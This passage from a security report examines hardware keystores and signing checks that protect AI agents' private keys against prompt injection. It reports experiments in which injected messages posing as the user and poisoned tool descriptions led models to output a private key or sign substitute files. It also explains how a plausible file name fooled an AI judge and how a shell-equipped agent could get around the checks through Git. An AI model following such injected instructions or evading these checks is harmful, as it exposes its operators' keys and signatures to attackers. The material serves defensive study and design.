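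In the toy RSA example, the program would send the handle and the digest 4 and receive the signature 16, but never the private key, 7. The handle contains no part of the key. Another program may get a different handle for the same key, so a copied handle is useless to a thief on another computer.

OASIS's *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 3.2* (2025) describes two levels of protection against copying. A "sensitive" key can't leave the device in readable form, but may leave in encrypted form. An "unextractable" key can't leave even in encrypted form, and nobody can make it extractable later. If the device generated the key and marked it unextractable from the start, there is no key file for an agent to read.

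The PIN is easier to steal. OASIS warns that a malicious program on the same computer can easily obtain it and can also change the commands sent to the device. As with a passphrase, the operator of an unattended agent has to store the PIN where software can find it. Suppose the invented company moved its certificate authority's key into a keystore and put the PIN in the certificate program's starting environment. The agent's tools could read the PIN, just as they could read the vault token. They might then use it to log in and sign certificates, but they couldn't take the key.

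Operators can also import an existing key and mark it unextractable. The device then protects its own copy, but the original file or a backup may still hold the key. The OASIS standard gives each key an attribute that shows whether the device generated it. If a key was ever in a file that an agent could read, it is safer to generate a new key in the device and revoke the old one.

### The experiment

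In August 2026, Sambrook and Sovio of Huawei's hardware security laboratory published an experiment on how well a keystore protects an agent's key. The laboratory has an interest in showing that hardware helps. They tested the publicly available models gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each model had standing instructions to follow all user and tool instructions without refusing. This helped separate the effect of the protections from the models' own resistance, but it probably also made the attacks succeed more often than they would against an ordinary agent.

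The user asked the agent to sign a contract. There were three versions of this task, such as checking the contract first or looking through emails for documents that needed signing. The attacker's text, based on a template from AgentDojo, was in the content the agent read. It posed as a message from the user and asked the agent to do something else first. The attacker had four goals:

- get a signature on a file of leaked budget data
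- get a signature on a poisoned contract
- get a signature on another document before the agent started the user's task
- make the agent read a private key file and output its contents.

Each model attempted every combination of task and goal four times, for 48 trials per model and 144 in total. The researchers then repeated all the trials with their protections on.

The experiment used two unprotected setups as baselines. For the theft goal, the agent had an ordinary file tool and could open a folder containing a private key file. For the three signing goals, the key was already in the keystore, but the checks on what the agent could sign were off. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. Some of the figures for individual models come from subtracting the published numbers from the totals.

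| Goal | Where the key was | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a substitute document (two goals) | Keystore, checks off | 4 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 16 of 72 |
| Sign another document first | Keystore, checks off | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 2 of 36 |
| Output the private key | Readable file | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 8 of 36 |

Sambrook and Sovio also combine all four goals into one figure, which falls from 18.1% to 0% with their protections on. That figure mixes theft from a file with misuse of a keystore, so the separate results are more informative.

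### Theft with and without a key file

When the agent could read a key file, it output the key in 8 of 36 trials (22.2%, with a 95% interval of 11.7% to 38.1%). When the key was in the keystore and there was no key file, it output the key in 0 of 36 trials.

The zero follows from the design, because an agent can't output a file that doesn't exist, and more trials would not strengthen this argument. The main finding on theft is the 22.2%, which shows that these models would sometimes have disclosed a key they could read. The agent only had to output the key, whereas a real attacker would also have needed a way to collect it.

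The results varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash disclosed the key in half of its trials. Qwen2.5-72B did not disclose it in any trial but was the easiest to trick into signing the wrong document, so a model that resists one attack may be vulnerable to another. The results may also depend on the provider running the model. In an earlier run through a different provider, attacks on gpt-oss-120b succeeded 21.7% of the time instead of 14.6%, and a different type of attack was the most successful.

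The true uncertainty is probably greater than the interval indicates, because the 36 trials provide less information than 36 independent trials would. They were four repeats of nine combinations of model and task, run at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly the same each time.

The researchers also tested a fourth model, Minimax-M27, but left it out of the combined results. It followed the attacker in only 1 of 48 trials across all four goals, so they couldn't have told whether their protections or the model had stopped an attack. Excluding it was fair in a test of the protections, but it means the 22.2% comes from models chosen because they follow injected text. Adding Minimax-M27's 12 theft trials would lower the rate to between 17% and 19%, depending on whether its one failure was a theft.

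### Why the hardware alone is not enough

With the key in the keystore and the checks off, the attacker still got signatures on substitute documents in 16 of 72 trials (22.2%) and on another document before the main task in 2 of 36 (5.6%). The substitution rate equals the theft rate by coincidence.

The keystore worked as designed in these trials. It received a valid handle and some data from a logged-in program, and nothing in the request showed that a stranger had chosen the document. OASIS states that after login, PKCS#11 doesn't restrict which of the device's operations a user may perform. ssh-agent has the same weakness.

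To prevent misuse, Sambrook and Sovio put several checks between the agent and the keystore. The most important is a comparison of hashes.

### Approving an exact file in advance

Suppose an engineer has already reviewed a patch, a set of changes to the code, and wants the agent only to apply and commit it. The check then works as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, trusted software calculates the patch's hash with a standard function called SHA-256 and registers it with the signing software. The agent has no tool that can change the registered hash.
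2. The agent reads the project, including a bug report in which an attacker tells it to sign a different patch.
3. The agent asks for a signature on the attacker's patch.
4. The signing software calculates the hash of what the agent submitted. It doesn't match the registered one, so the software refuses the request without passing it to the keystore.

The comparison takes less than a millisecond and doesn't involve a language model, so the attacker can't talk the software out of it.

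The toy hash function from earlier, which takes the last digit of a message, shows why the choice of function matters. The approved message 1204 has the hash 4, so the software would refuse 1205 but accept 1214, whose hash is also 4. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible results, which makes it impractical to find a second file with the same hash.

When the contract's hash was registered, none of the 108 trials with a signing goal produced an unauthorised signature. This result also follows from the design, because the attacker's files differed from the contract. With the protections on, the agents attempted ten legitimate tasks, and the protections blocked none of them.

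The check ensures that the agent gets a signature only on the approved file, but the engineer may have missed a malicious line in that file. The software stores only one hash at a time. A list of approved hashes could let an attacker substitute one approved document for another.

The prototype can't yet sign real Git commits. A commit includes a timestamp and a reference to the previous commit, which don't exist when the engineer approves the patch. The prototype therefore signs only the commit message and an identifier for the project's files, and Git can't verify that signature without further work.

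An agent may also be able to bypass the checks. Git can be set up to use a keystore directly, and an agent with a shell on such a machine could get a signature by making an ordinary commit. Sambrook and Sovio say operators must give the agent a different key from the one people's own tools use, and keep the direct connection off any machine the agent can reach.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

The attacks so far came from documents. To test attacks through tool descriptions, the researchers used *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that adds a poisoned tool to the genuine tools of 45 real MCP servers. Some of the poisoned tools' descriptions contain requests for the user's SSH private key, as in Invariant Labs' demonstration, but here the agent reads the key with a legitimate tool and never runs the poisoned one.

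Wang and colleagues tested 20 model configurations. They counted an attack as successful if the agent requested the harmful action, whether or not an attacker received any data. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average and 72.8% of the time against the most vulnerable model, o1-mini. Every model explicitly refused fewer than 3% of the attacks.

Sambrook and Sovio first ran the benchmark's attacks unchanged on their three models, and between 36.7% and 48.3% succeeded. When they adapted the attacks to target signing, the success rates fell to between 3.1% and 9.4%. But three descriptions they wrote to redirect a signature worked in 9 of 9 trials with gpt-oss-120b, 8 of 9 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and none of 9 with Qwen2.5-72B. The low rates for the adapted attacks are therefore a poor guide to how often an attacker who writes for the target would succeed.

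All of these attacks on signing failed when the correct document's hash was registered. The software checks only the file against that hash, so it doesn't matter whether the hostile text arrived in a document or a tool description.

### Approving a file that does not exist yet

If the engineer instead asks the agent to find a bug and write the fix, no patch exists to hash before the agent starts. The agent has to read the project, which may contain hostile text, before it can write one. In this case, the signing software sends every signature request to a person and refuses any that nobody approves in time.

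The researchers tested this rule with agents that were told to process an inbox and sign whatever needed signing. The attack was a poisoned tool description meant to redirect the signature to another file. It worked in 56 of 60 trials with gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V4-Flash when the protections were absent, and never worked with the approval rule.

But no person judged any of the requests. Requests in the attack trials waited until they timed out, and the software automatically approved those in the tests of legitimate work. The result shows that the malicious requests reached the point where a person would decide, but not that the person would have refused them.

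People often approve such requests out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, although most of these are probably harmless. According to the blog Hyrax, the share of paid testers who refused a dangerous command in an Anthropic test fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If people refused malicious signature requests at the test's overall rate of 13.6%, about 48 of the 56 successful attacks would still have worked.

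People may be more careful with signatures, which an agent needs less often than permission to run a command. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests they pay more attention to larger decisions. The approval request would have to show the patch, not only a file name as in the Antigravity attack. The prototype also does not limit how many requests it sends to a person, so an attacker could try to wear that person down.

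PKCS#11 has an option that requires the PIN for each signature. If only a person knows the PIN, the agent can't sign anything while that person is away. However, the option doesn't show the person what they are signing.

### An AI judge and a plausible file name

The researchers added a second language model as a judge to reduce the number of requests that reach a person. It compares the user's original request with a short description of the proposed signature, which includes the file's name, its size and part of its hash. The judge isn't given the document or the agent's explanation, so an attacker can't use either to persuade it, but an attacker can still influence the file name.

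The researchers switched off the hash check and human approval to test the judge alone. The user asked the agent to sign contract.txt, but a poisoned tool description contained an instruction to sign a different file.

| Name of the attacker's file | Unauthorised signatures without the judge | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| appendix_b.txt | 54 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| contract_v2_final_approved.txt | 45 of 60 | 44 of 60 |

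The judge blocked the unrelated name every time, but didn't block the plausible one in any of the 60 trials. It also didn't help when the user hadn't named a file. In that test, run only on gpt-oss-120b, the attacker obtained 20 signatures in 30 trials with the judge and 19 without it.

A stronger model might flag more file names, but a file called contract_v2_final_approved.txt could well be the one the user wants. To tell, the judge would have to compare the file's contents with what they should be, and it isn't shown the contents. Sambrook and Sovio draw a similar conclusion and don't rely on the judge for security. The judge can save a person from rejecting clumsy attacks by hand, but an attacker can get past it by choosing a more plausible name.

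### Real hardware and signing delays

The main tests used SoftHSMv2, a program that imitates a hardware keystore. It has to hold the raw key in ordinary memory while it signs, so the key was still in software. The agent couldn't take the key because its tools only let it do things like list keys, read permitted files, fetch web pages and request signatures. An agent with a shell under the same account might have reached the key. Real hardware would protect the key better against such an agent, but the experiment didn't test this.

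The researchers also connected their software to a real TPM, and it passed all their functional tests. They didn't repeat the attacks with the TPM, arguing that the checks don't depend on the device. That argument is reasonable for the hash comparison, which happens before a request reaches the keystore.

The TPM was much slower than the emulator, especially when several agents used it at once.

| Setup | Average delay, one agent | Average delay, 20 agents at once |
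|---|---|---|
| Emulator without the AI judge | 0.05 seconds | 0.17 seconds |
| Emulator with the AI judge | 0.64 seconds | 23.6 seconds |
| TPM without the AI judge | 1.3 seconds | 31 seconds |

With 20 agents, 67 of the 100 requests to the TPM failed, nearly all because the agents' five-minute sessions ended before the chip had finished. These failures produced no unauthorised signatures, but they would interrupt legitimate work. Delays of a second or so hardly matter for a commit or a software release, but they would be a problem for a service that signs many requests a second. Sambrook and Sovio say their design isn't meant for such services.

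### The hardware rule for code signing

Software publishers already have to keep some private keys in hardware. Operating systems use code-signing certificates to identify who published a program. The CA/Browser Forum, an industry group of certificate authorities and software makers, sets the rules for publicly trusted certificates. Entrust's *CA/Browser Forum Updates Requirements for Code Signing Certificate Private Keys* (2022) explains that publishers could previously generate ordinary code-signing keys in software, which made the keys easy to copy.

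Since 1 June 2023, certificate authorities have had to ensure that publishers generate, store and use their private keys in certified hardware (CA/Browser Forum, *Code Signing Baseline Requirements*, 2026). Publishers can prove this with key attestation, which uses a certificate from the device's manufacturer to check that the device generated the key and can't export it. This also addresses the problem of imported keys leaving copies behind.

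The rule is a useful precedent because it applies to keys whose theft would harm many people besides their owner. It shows that the industry considered software storage too risky for such keys and that a hardware requirement is workable. The rule wasn't designed for AI agents, though, and its adoption doesn't tell us how many thefts it has prevented.

It also applies only to publicly trusted code-signing certificates, not to other keys an agent might hold, such as ordinary SSH keys or the keys developers use to sign Git commits. It explicitly excludes certificate authorities that companies run only for internal use, so the invented company could legally and routinely keep its most valuable key in software.

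Some publishers use a signing service, a company that keeps the key and signs code on request. The CA/Browser Forum requires such services to have controls against "theft or misuse" and to authenticate whoever requests a signature. One permitted method is to authenticate the publisher's server. An agent on that server could pass this check even while following an attacker's instructions, because the check doesn't identify who chose the code to be signed.
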